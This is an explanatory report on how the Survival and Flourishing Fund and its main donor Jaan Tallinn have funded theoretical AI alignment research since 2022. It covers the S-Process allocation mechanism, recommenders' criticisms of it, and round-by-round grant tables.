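# The Survival and Flourishing Fund and theoretical AI alignment research since 2022

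## The Fund, its main donor and the research in question

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic body that collects grant applications, recruits outside evaluators to assess them and recommends to donors which ones to fund. It began in 2019 and aims to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Most of the money it has directed has come from the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Most of its recent recommendations concern artificial intelligence, and they go to policy institutes, university labs, training programmes and groups that test commercial models. A smaller number go to people who use mathematics and philosophy to study what an intelligent agent is. They hope the answers will eventually help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Whether SFF has been the backstop for their work, a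 donor that keeps paying when others will not, depends on what it gave, to whom, and who else was giving.

### A fund with little money of its own

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs a website and an evaluation process, and donors decide how to use the results. It started with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research on catastrophic risks and had been giving away Tallinn's donations. SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that holds the money and makes the grants that the account's adviser proposes. SFF's grant list attributes about $2.9 million in grants to this account, so other donations must have added to the founding grant. The last of those grants dates from the second half of 2020. Since then, every grant in the list has come from an outside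 donor, whom SFF calls a Funder. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), develops the software, runs operations and processes some of the grants.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. He also helped design its evaluation method, the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), which turns evaluators' numerical judgments into grant amounts. Critch had earlier been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where much of the theoretical work in question began. It is hard to say how much his background affected SFF's grants, because different people evaluate each round. MIRI received $340,000 in the first half of 2020 and $543,000 in the second, but SFF lists no grants under MIRI's own name in 2021 or 2022.

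SFF has its own vocabulary. A round is a cycle of six to eight months in which applicants apply by a deadline and a panel of evaluators, called Recommenders, rates them. A recommendation is the amount that a round proposes for one applicant, though the Funder may not pay it. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $460,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a research and fellowship organisation, but SFF's cumulative grant list does not include it. A Speculation Grant is a quick grant that a trusted individual approves before the round ends, and SFF later deducts it from whatever the round recommends. Aaronson (2022), one such individual, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. A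 matching pledge, which SFF introduced in 2025, is money that the Funder pays only if the recipient raises donations from others. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives a grant on behalf of a project with no charity of its own.

Fiscal sponsors matter more to theorists than to most applicants because much theoretical work is done by one or two people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not recommend money to individuals without a sponsor, so its 2025 tables list the independent researcher John Wentworth under Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and James Payor under the Good Forever Foundation. In 2023 the Fund referred projects without a host institution to a sister programme, SFP, which offered smaller grants and service contracts.

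### How much money, and whose

The round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcements add up to about $146 million through 2025, and about $210 million including the 2026 Main Round.

| Year | Total ($ million) | Main Funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | 2.0 | SFF's own account |
| 2020 | 5.4 | SFF's own account, Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb |
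| 2021 | 19.4 | Tallinn, McCaleb, Casey and Family Foundation |
| 2022 | 18.1 | Tallinn |
| 2023 | 42.3 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | 24.0 | Tallinn; in a round on AI hardware, also the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson |
| 2025 | 34.9 | Tallinn |
| 2026 (Main Round) | 63.6 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz |

These figures mix several kinds of money. Until the first half of 2023 SFF reported sums as distributed, and since then it has reported sums it expects donors to distribute. The 2023 total includes $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended and that Tallinn asked SFF to include in its announcement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). About $9.7 million of the 2025 total consists of matching pledges, which recipients lose if they do not raise the outside money. The sum leaves out a small round in the third quarter of 2019, three 2026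 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and roughly $16.6 million that SFF lists for 2024 under its Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications.

SFF forecast $14 million to $28 million for its 2026 round, but the total came to more than twice the upper figure. Much of the surplus came from Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. He gave about $29 million, according to SFF's list. Earlier co-funders gave far less. McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, for example, gave about $1 million over four rounds.

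Tallinn became known as one of the engineers behind the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet telephone service Skype. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that he had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor, though he was much less famous than Elon Musk. For each year from 2020 to 2024, Tallinn publicly pledged to give at least 20,000 times the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, and he comfortably exceeded the pledge. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million of grants against a commitment of $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million, more than twice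 the total of SFF's two 2024 rounds, against a commitment of $42 million. He kept giving after the pledge ended, promising at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round, and complained that its funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

As Funder, Tallinn publishes his priorities, decides how far to defer to each Recommender and can adjust the final amounts. He can also ignore the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million on his own initiative to Max Tegmark's group at MIT, for which the evaluators had recommended $223,000. Recommenders, however, are free to back applications outside his stated priorities.

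Tallinn, who is also an investor in the AI company Anthropic, warned that humanity could face extinction within years without regulation and called for a moratorium on developing frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). This belief gives him an obvious reason to prefer research that can matter soon, but he might also conclude that a moratorium would allow time for theory that needs decades.

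FLI became a Funder in 2023, though SFF's documents are inconsistent about whether it joined in the first or second round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* named only Tallinn. The published results named FLI beside him, but SFF's cumulative list credits every grant of that round to Tallinn. The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) listed FLI as one of two Funders, and FLI funded four grants in that round, worth about $1.55 million. It gave about $1 million more in the 2024 hardware round. None of the grants that SFF credits to FLI went to theoretical alignment research; the 2023 recipients were three policy organisations and AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. Because Tallinn had co-founded FLI, its arrival also diversified SFF's sources less than adding a second Funder might suggest.

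### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are, meant to support later work on aligning AI. One of its questions is when a machine can rely on a successor more capable than itself.

A program that builds a better program to pursue its goal cannot check every decision the successor will make, because if it could work them all out beforehand it would not need a successor. It has to rely on the successor's reasoning in general. Suppose that both programs reason by formal proof in the same logical system, and that the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe. To certify this design, the first program needs the general principle that whatever the system proves safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, implies that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable,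 then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, so the first program would again have to check each decision in advance. MIRI's researchers spent years looking for ways round this obstacle. The problem is typical of the field because ordinary theories of rational choice assume an agent that stands outside the world it reasons about, and they fail when the agent has to reason about itself.

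This research is unlikely to make chatbots safer within a year. For a theorem about idealised agents to affect a real system, researchers have to show that the idealisation resembles the system and turn the theorem into a method, and a developer has to use that method. Any of these steps can take years or fail. There is also very little to measure along the way. A mathematician can check that a proof is valid, but no test settles whether its definitions capture what "goal" or "belief" ought to mean, and a bad definition can look promising for a long time. SFF evaluators estimating how much good the next $100,000 would do therefore have to rely on their judgment of the people and ideas.

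Experimental safety researchers study models that already exist. They alter a language model's training or examine its internal workings, and measure what changes. Results can arrive in weeks, other teams can replicate them, and failures are usually noticeable. But findings about today's models may not hold for later, more capable ones, which is the standard argument for doing theory as well. Some groups do both, such as Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how real neural networks develop during training.

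### The position in late 2022

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, ended with it. The Future Fund had opened that February with plans to give away at least $100 million within the year, and AI safety was among its main causes. Its staff resigned within days of the crisis and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Groups that had already received money had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would try to reclaim it. At the end of the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and experimental work on language models, which was already growing, began to attract researchers and donors much faster. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* later offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research and remarked on how many researchers had switched into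 the field. Both changes affected SFF. It had forecast about $10 million for its first round of 2023 but distributed $21 million, perhaps partly because of the loss of FTX money. The largest recommendation in that round, $3.2 million, went to a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested language models for dangerous abilities.

### Sorting the grantees

SFF does not label its grants as theoretical or experimental, so any figure for its support of theory depends on how its grantees are classified. Here, a grantee counts as a core theory group if its main work is agent foundations or closely related mathematics. Examples are the Eisenstat Research Program, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and the research of Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell. A mixed group combines theory with experiments, training or field-building, as Timaeus and PIBBSS do. All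 other grantees, from biosecurity labs to AI policy institutes, belong to neither group.

This report sorts grants by the organisation that did the work, rather than the charity that received the money. Otherwise, money that MIRI received as fiscal sponsor for AI Impacts, which does no agent foundations research, would look like funding for agent foundations.

The largest difficulty in estimating SFF's direct support for theory is that nearly all its grants are labelled general support, which recipients can spend on any of their work. When SFF recommended about $1 million to PIBBSS in 2025, it did not say how much was for theory, and perhaps nobody had decided. The actual figure therefore lies between the total for the core groups alone and the total with the mixed groups included in full.

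Some grantees also changed over time. MIRI was the original home of agent foundations, but in 2024 it turned to policy and public communication and its theorists left, so a grant to MIRI in 2020 paid for quite different work from one in 2025. ARC had both a theory team and a model-testing team when SFF recommended $2.2 million for it in late 2022. The testers later left to form a separate organisation, METR, and by the time of its 2024 recommendation ARC was a mathematical research group. It is fairest to class each grantee by its main work at the time of the recommendation, which makes ARC mixed in 2022 and core in 2024, and MIRI neither from 2024 on. Payor is harder to class. SFF described the purpose of his grant in 2025 as research he led, and in 2026 as "Formal Verification Foundations Research", which concerns proofs that software behaves as specified. He stays in the core group because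 he is a mathematician working on closely related problems, though a stricter classification could exclude him.

The classification misses some indirect support for theorists. Lightcone Infrastructure falls into neither category, but it runs LessWrong, where much agent foundations research first appears. SFF has also recommended grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds individual researchers, including some theorists.

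## How the S-Process turns judgments into grants

Each SFF evaluator, called a Recommender, enters numbers for how much good more money would do at each applicant, rather than voting on a list of grants. Software then calculates which grants would follow if the Funder relied on those numbers. The Funder can rerun the calculation with other budgets, or with other Recommenders in charge, before committing any money, which is why SFF calls the method a simulation. Depending on how the software combines them, the same three opinions can lead to a grant that covers most of a theory group's budget or only about a third of it.

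### Drawing the curves

For each applicant, a Recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves slope downwards because a group usually spends its first money on what it needs most. The simplest is a straight line, a(1 − x/m), where x is the applicant's total funding so far, a is the value of its first dollar, and m is the amount beyond which more money would do no good. If a is 10 and m is $600,000, the first dollar is worth 10 and the dollar after $300,000 is worth 5. Each Recommender's scale is arbitrary, so a value of 10 is meaningful only relative to that Recommender's other values.

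Recommenders used to have little more freedom than this formula gives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI under his first name, has served in four SFF rounds. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi (2024) writes that panels once set only the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money had no value, and how much the curve bent between them. This rewarded large requests, because a bigger request raises m in the formula and keeps the curve high for longer. A group that asked for $500,000 almost automatically had an easier time getting its first $100,000 than a group that asked for less. By 2024 Recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, which let them give a group's first $100,000 a very high priority and the rest almost none. The change probably helped theorists who work alone or in pairs, because they need only a salary or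 two and cannot make a convincing case for millions.

### Taking turns

Once each Recommender has a budget, the software cycles through the panel. On each turn, it gives $1,000 from one Recommender's budget to the applicant that Recommender values most at that point, given the money each applicant has already received from anyone. It repeats this until every budget runs out.

Suppose three Recommenders, A, B and C, direct $300,000 each, and three groups have applied: a lab that evaluates AI models, a policy group and a theory group. A and B both value the first dollar to the lab at 10 and the first dollar to the policy group at 8, think each of these groups could use up to $600,000, and see no value in funding the theory group. C values funding only the theory group, starting at 10 for the first dollar and falling to zero at $400,000.

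A and B fund the lab first. Once it has $120,000, they value its next dollar at 8, the same as the policy group's first dollar. From then on, they split their money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both groups. Their combined $600,000 runs out when the lab has about $333,000 and the policy group has about $267,000. Meanwhile, C's full $300,000 goes to the theory group. A and B think this money is wasted, but their opinion doesn't affect the grant.

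If the panel instead spent the same $900,000 as one body, it would follow the average of the three curves. The theory group's first dollar would be worth only 3.3, the average of C's 10 and the other two members' zeros, while the lab would start at 6.7 and the policy group at 5.3. The first $525,000 would go to the lab and the policy group. The theory group would end with about $140,000, less than half of what C alone would have given it.

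| Applicant | Taking turns | Average of the three curves | Taking turns, with half of C's budget moved to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations lab | $333,000 | $405,000 | $400,000 |
| Policy group | $267,000 | $356,000 | $350,000 |
| Theory group | $300,000 | $140,000 | $150,000 |

Mild approval also counts for little when Recommenders take turns. If A and B valued the first dollar to the theory group at 4 instead of zero, they would still give it nothing, because their last dollars to the lab and the policy group are worth about 4.4 to them. Under averaging, the same mild approval would raise the theory group's grant from $140,000 to about $227,000. An applicant everybody quite likes can therefore do worse than one a single person loves. Zvi advised applicants that finding a champion matters most.

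### Discussion, and the Funder's last word

Recommenders see the simulated grants while they can still change their minds. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the panel in the first half of 2023 chose its discussion topics by approval voting, in which each member votes for as many topics as they like. In 2024 each track held three or four three-hour meetings, and its members read applications, interviewed applicants and adjusted their curves between meetings. The fund's rules for 2026 let Recommenders revise until the end of the final meeting. In these meetings, C might persuade A that the theory group deserves money, or A might talk C out of it.

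The Funder then draws the same kind of curve for each Recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct the next dollar. Suppose the Funder in the example gives all three Recommenders the curve 10(1 − x/$600,000), where x is now the money that the Recommender directs. Each gets $300,000. If the Funder has half as much confidence in C and starts C's curve at 5 instead of 10, C's budget falls to $150,000 and A and B get $375,000 each. The theory group's grant also halves, although neither its application nor C's opinion of it has changed.

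Recommenders do not know their budgets when they draw their curves, so they have to rank applicants over a wide range of possible amounts. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped to build the S-Process, explained this in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, a software founder who had applied to SFF himself. He said the Funder can see what each further million would buy, and can cut the total or withdraw if the Recommenders' reasoning looks poor. The budgets can end up far from SFF's forecasts. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the three-person Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, against a forecast of $2 million to $4 million.

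The curves extend past the money available, so SFF can also calculate what grants a richer Funder would have made. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF reran the finished round with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million to show other donors where their money might go. Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders covered the first $5 million, and SFF divided the next $10 million among the Recommenders in proportion to those curves. METR would have received another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger one, Timaeus $100,000 and $450,000, and the charity that sponsors James Payor's research $10,000 and $40,000. The last figures suggest the panel thought a single theorist would quickly run out of good uses for money.

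The Funder adjusts individual amounts by hand only after all this. Throughout the round, Funders and Recommenders may talk to each other as much as they like outside the process.

### How far one enthusiast can carry a project

SFF says in its announcements that the process favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that the whole panel likes, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. This rule works well for speculative research if its value lies in a few large successes that most people would not have predicted. It also suits a Funder who wants to hear from people who disagree, since none of them has to persuade the others.

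The rule protects theory only when someone like C is on the panel and the Funder trusts that person with a substantial budget. Because SFF and the Funder invite a new panel for each round, a theory group with a champion one year could lose nearly all its support the next, even if its work hasn't changed. This is awkward for research that may need a decade, and it means the algorithm alone cannot make SFF a backstop. Most of the protection comes from whom Tallinn appoints and how far he defers to them.

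Turn-taking also limits how much a champion can do. In the example, the theory group could use $400,000, but C has only $300,000, and C's scores don't affect how A's money is spent. Starting the theory group at 1,000 instead of 10 would change nothing, because C already gives it all $300,000.

### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

Since 2024 the panel has included a simulated member, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This software averages all the Recommenders' curves and uses the result to allocate its own budget. According to the 2025 announcement, the average gives each Recommender equal influence. Some such weighting is necessary because the scales are arbitrary. Without it, a person who scored applicants from 0 to 100 would count for ten times as much as one who scored them from 0 to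 10. Habryka told Chen that every round has also included an AI Recommender, though SFF's tables for 2024 and 2025 credit no money to one.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended in 2024, and $3.58 million of $34.33 million in 2025. With about a tenth of the money, it reduces the influence of individual recommenders, but one enthusiastic recommender can still secure a grant for an applicant. Applicants with wide support benefit most from it. In 2025, FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. In the same round, PIBBSS received $1.002 million from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

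The evidence is mixed on whether averaging hurts theory, as the worked example suggests it would. In 2024 the Eisenstat Research Program received $103,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which fits the example. In 2025, however, it received $147,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, and CORAL, John Wentworth, David Lorell and Payor received smaller sums. The five together received about $302,000, over 8% of the Synthetic Mean Recommender's money, compared with only about 4% of the whole round. Averaging hurts groups with only one supporter, but by 2025 each of these had more than one, since all five also received money from both the Main and the Freedom Track that year.

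The average also means that every score a Recommender gives now has some effect. Zvi gave this as his reason for rating applicants he did not intend to fund from his own budget. Before 2024, he could have left those curves rough without changing anyone's grant.

### Objecting in public

Because Recommenders take turns, none of them can vote against a grant. A Recommender who thinks a project is harmful can argue with its champion, lower the project's average, or appeal to the Funder, but cannot stop another Recommender from funding it. SFF instead lets Recommenders publicly disendorse a grant, which the published tables mark with one asterisk, or two if at least two people object. A single objection used to keep a grant off the public list, until a 2021 panel voted unanimously to abolish that rule.

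Asterisks are rare. The first round of 2023 had none. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws, received $119,000 and two asterisks. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received $667,000 with two, and Zig Zag Technology received $30,000 with one. Ovelle's grant shows how little effect an objection can have. At least two panel members publicly objected to it, yet $108,000 of the money came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's curves.

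None of the theory groups in the 2024 and 2025 tables has an asterisk. Sceptics of agent foundations apparently think it is unlikely to help, which is a reason to score it at zero, but not that it is dangerous. Turn-taking handles this kind of disagreement best.

### Gaming the process

Applicants can game the S-Process by asking for more than they need. In the example, if the lab convinced A and B that it could use $1.2 million instead of $600,000, its grant would rise from $333,000 to about $462,000 at the policy group's expense, even though A and B valued the lab's first dollar the same as before. Zvi described this incentive after his first round, in 2021, and in 2024 he found many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent. He made one pass through the list just to correct for this, marking up modest requests and refusing to reward inflated ones. He guessed that asking for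 more still helped slightly on average, but he knew it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

Recommenders face a subtler temptation, which Habryka described to Chen as ranking an organisation low because one expects somebody else to fund it. Suppose C also values the evaluations lab, exactly as A and B do. If C reports this honestly, some of C's money goes to the lab, and the three groups end with $360,000, $300,000 and $240,000. If C scores the lab at zero, A and B still fund it, so the lab loses only about $27,000 while the theory group gains $60,000. That result is better by C's own values, which gives C a reason to hide a sincere opinion.

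Habryka thinks the main safeguard is that the Funder comes last, and so can check whether people have reasoned honestly and give less to those who have not. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious, and he praised SFF for shutting out those who try. This is plausible for crude cases, but it is harder to see how a Funder would catch C, who only has to leave one lab unscored among 200 applicants, unless C had praised the lab in a meeting. *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, makes people who back the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets, though anyone who hid their interest would still avoid paying their share.

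Nobody outside the panels can tell how common such behaviour is. SFF allows Recommenders to publish their own scores if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it, but in its announcements SFF reports only the money each track gave.

### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

SFF asks Recommenders for about 30 hours per round. In 2026 they had more than 200 applications to review, even after the weakest were removed by requiring applicants to win a Speculation Grant first. That left at most nine minutes per application before any meetings, or five or six if the meetings took as long as they did in 2024. Zvi wrote that he has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and that in 2026 the process was "clearly breaking down". Recommenders had to go back over all the applications several times, in small pieces of work that he found fairly unproductive. His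 overall view was still positive.

Zvi also mentioned a critical post by "Zack" and called its specific complaints valid. The post is almost certainly *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a first-time Main Track Recommender whom a fellow panellist calls Zach. He complained that the required tasks alone took much more than 30 hours. One task allowed an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score his interest in each from 0 to 4, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. The applications were so long that he thinks he read none of them in full, and Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. He also pointed out that the Funder sets budgets at the end and tends to trust Recommenders who have done more work, so anyone who wants influence has a reason to work far more than 30 hours.

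Ethan, who runs SFC, the company that operates the process, disputed parts of the post in a reply. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but only had to form opinions on 50, and they could use the software to divide the proposals among themselves. The fault that made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. He accepted that the software does not always meet a high standard. SFC's edit log showed that one of Zach's notes had been reverted and three others truncated. He argued that shortening the application would attract more careless submissions, which would take attention away from serious applicants.

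A more serious complaint was that some of the curves, on which the method depends entirely, were wrong. Zach wrote that one experienced Recommender's curves had implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and that this person changed them after he objected. A panellist who thought he might be that Recommender replied that the choice had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post. Zach suspected that most such errors were too subtle for anyone to notice. Zvi also worried that a single number for the next dollar's value has to reflect many conflicting considerations, but he saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated.

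Habryka argued that SFF should not want every Recommender to look at every application. He would let them specialise, so that nobody has to judge biodefence projects they do not understand. Specialisation could help or hurt theoretical research. A specialist in agent foundations would have time to read the mathematics, but the other Recommenders could then skip it, and the group would depend even more on whether SFF had appointed such a specialist.

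Lack of time also favours people whom the Recommenders already know, for example through LessWrong. Zvi wrote in 2024 that he felt most confident when he had one signal that was hard to fake, either someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or excellent work that he could verify. He admitted that this put outsiders at a disadvantage and did not know how to fix it. This probably affects theorists strongly, because nobody can judge an unfamiliar theory of agency in nine minutes.

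Zach still judged SFF's grants moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. Two of his other complaints matter especially for slow research. Nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year, and most Recommenders are new to the work, so each panel has to judge a long project almost from scratch. He also thought Recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last, and to whether Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would fund the applicant if SFF did not. A donor who wants to act as a backstop has to consider this. Zvi did so in 2024, when he gave extra weight to groups that other donors would find hard to judge, but he did it on his own initiative. Zach complained that the software does nothing to prompt it.

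## What theory groups received in each round

In the six main rounds from late 2022 to 2026, SFF recommended about $6.1 million for core theory groups, just under 4% of a total of roughly $157 million. Mixed groups received another $9.6 million, about 6%. Nearly four-fifths of the core groups' money came in 2025 and 2026, and in one round of 2023 SFF's own process gave them $4,000.

Among the recipients, the Topos Institute develops category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, and applies it to science and software. Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher, leads the Eisenstat Research Program. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and Dovetail are small organisations that work on agent foundations. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute counts as core here mostly because of its name, since SFF's tables give little else about it.

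Among the mixed groups, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) in Prague studies how large numbers of people and AI systems interact. Simplex interprets neural networks using a theory of prediction that began in physics. Iliad runs conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit, has supported mathematical alignment research alongside policy work.

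The table gives recommended amounts in thousands of dollars. A dash means that SFF's process recommended nothing.

| Group | 2022-H2 | 2023-H1 | 2023-H2 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | 653 | 69 | 4 | 213 | 220 | 643 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), as core | – | – | – | 197 | – | – |
| Eisenstat Research Program | – | – | – | 103 | 593 | 500 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | – | – | – | 53 | 85 | 126 |
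| James Payor | – | – | – | – | 202 | 207 |
| AFFINE (two grants in 2025) | – | – | – | – | 244 | 203 |
| John Wentworth | – | – | – | – | 258 | – |
| David Lorell | – | – | – | – | 230 | – |
| CORAL | – | – | – | – | 140 | – |
| Live Theory, then Groundless Alignment | – | – | – | – | 128 | 16 |
| Dovetail | – | – | – | – | – | 1,019 |
| **Core total** | 653 | 69 | 4 | 566 | 2,100 | 2,714 |
| ARC, as mixed | 2,179 | – | – | – | – | – |
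| PIBBSS | – | 460 | 186 | – | 1,014 | 564 |
| ACS | – | – | 12 | 64 | 706 | 1,580 |
| Timaeus | – | – | 426 | 343 | 276 | 829 |
| Simplex | – | – | – | 74 | – | 647 |
| ALTER | – | – | – | – | 82 | – |
| Iliad | – | – | – | – | – | 179 |
| **Mixed total** | 2,179 | 460 | 624 | 481 | 2,078 | 3,799 |
| Round total ($ million) | 10.0 | 21.0 | 9.16 | 19.01 | 34.33 | 63.64 |
| Core share | 6.5% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
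| Core and mixed share | 28.3% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

SFF rounded its totals for the two earliest rounds, whose listed grants add up to slightly less ($9.5 million and $20.5 million). The 2026 total is the amount SFF expects donors to distribute. The 2023-H2 column leaves out the separate Lightspeed programme.

### A large grant to ARC, then almost nothing

Most of the 28% in late 2022 came from one grant to ARC. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2.179 million for ARC, more than a fifth of the round, and $653,000 for Topos, the third-largest recipient after ARC and Lightcone Infrastructure.

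ARC did both theory and model testing at the time, and nobody has published how it split the money. Theoretical research received about 17% of the round if half of ARC's money went to theory, or close to the 6.5% that went to Topos if almost all of it went to testing.

For comparison, SFF recommended $425,000 for ACS, $400,000 for ALTER and $397,000 for Topos in the previous round, in the first half of 2022. Together these made up about 15% of the round's $8.1 million. So theory and related fields did fairly well in 2022 even without ARC, but almost none of the money went to agent foundations in the narrow sense.

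In the first half of 2023 the total awarded more than doubled, but Topos was the only core theory group in the results. It received $69,000, all of which it had already been awarded as a Speculation Grant. PIBBSS received $460,000. ARC received $3.247 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund specified that this grant was for the evaluations team, so it is not counted here. The grant was almost as large as the $3.4 million that the core groups received in the first five rounds combined.

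The fund's figure for core theory is even lower in the second half of 2023, but it leaves out Lightspeed Grants, a programme running at the same time that also distributed mainly Tallinn's money and chose its grants first. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, a new agent foundations organisation, $266,000 for Payor and $100,400 for a project called "Jha Agent Foundations Research". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that it took these amounts into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both programmes, so its panel had less reason to support theorists. Across both programmes, core groups received about 4.6% of $18.78 million, and core and mixed groups together received about 11%.

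The cumulative list on SFF's website omits most of this funding, so anyone who adds it up without the round's own announcement will greatly underestimate what theorists received in 2023. The list shows $55,000 for Orthogonal, which is only the unpaid second part of the Lightspeed grant. Orthogonal was due $713,000, made up of the $438,000 that Lightspeed had already awarded and a $275,000 Speculation Grant that replaced the second part. The list shows $23,000 for ALTER, although Lightspeed recommended $339,900.

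### Recovery in 2024 and 2025

Four core groups received money in 2024, up from one. Topos received $213,000, ARC (by then a mathematical research group) $197,000, Eisenstat $103,000 and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $53,000. The total of $566,000 was 3% of the $19.01 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year.

Two of the four received considerably more through decisions made outside the panel. The Metaphysics Institute had already received a Speculation Grant of $260,000, five times what the panel thought it should get, and it kept the larger sum. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Topos received a further $400,000 from SFF's Initiative Committee. Of this, $300,000 was for CatColab, a program for building mathematical models collaboratively. This kind of software development is not closely related to alignment theory, which is one reason to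 doubt whether Topos belongs with the core groups.

In 2025, funding for the core groups almost quadrupled to $2.1 million, while the round grew by about 80%. Most of the increase went to recipients who were not in the 2024 results. AFFINE, CORAL, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor and Live Theory, a conceptual research project, together accounted for $1.2 million. Eisenstat's recommendation rose from $103,000 to $593,000. ARC was no longer in the results, and Topos and the Metaphysics Institute received slightly more than before.

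Mixed groups received about the same amount, $2.08 million, most of it for PIBBSS ($1.01 million) and ACS ($706,000). About three-quarters of the mixed groups' money was conditional on outside donations, compared with 4% of the core groups' money.

Core theory's share of about 6% in 2025 was its largest since late 2022. Nine groups split it, most of them working directly on agent foundations, which was an improvement on 2022, when Topos received the whole core share.

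### 2026: a larger round and a second donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has finalised the results of its 2026 Main Round, which *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* had scheduled for September 2026. The fund awarded much more than it had forecast. Core groups received $2.71 million, 29% more than in 2025, but their share of the round fell from 6.1% to 4.3% because the total grew by 85%.

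The dollar total for core groups rose only because of Dovetail, which had never received an SFF grant before. It was recommended $1.019 million, the largest sum for any core group in these six rounds. Without Dovetail, the core total would have fallen to about $1.7 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists each donor's contribution separately, and the split for theory is lopsided. Amounts are again in thousands of dollars.

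| Group | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | 19 | 1,000 |
| Topos Institute | 424 | 219 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | 65 | 435 |
| James Payor | 9 | 198 |
| AFFINE | 37 | 166 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 44 | 82 |
| Groundless Alignment | 16 | – |
| **Core total** | 614 | 2,100 |
| ACS | 958 | 622 |
| Timaeus | 685 | 144 |
| Simplex | 250 | 397 |
| PIBBSS | 564 | – |
| Iliad | 179 | – |
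| **Mixed total** | 2,636 | 1,163 |

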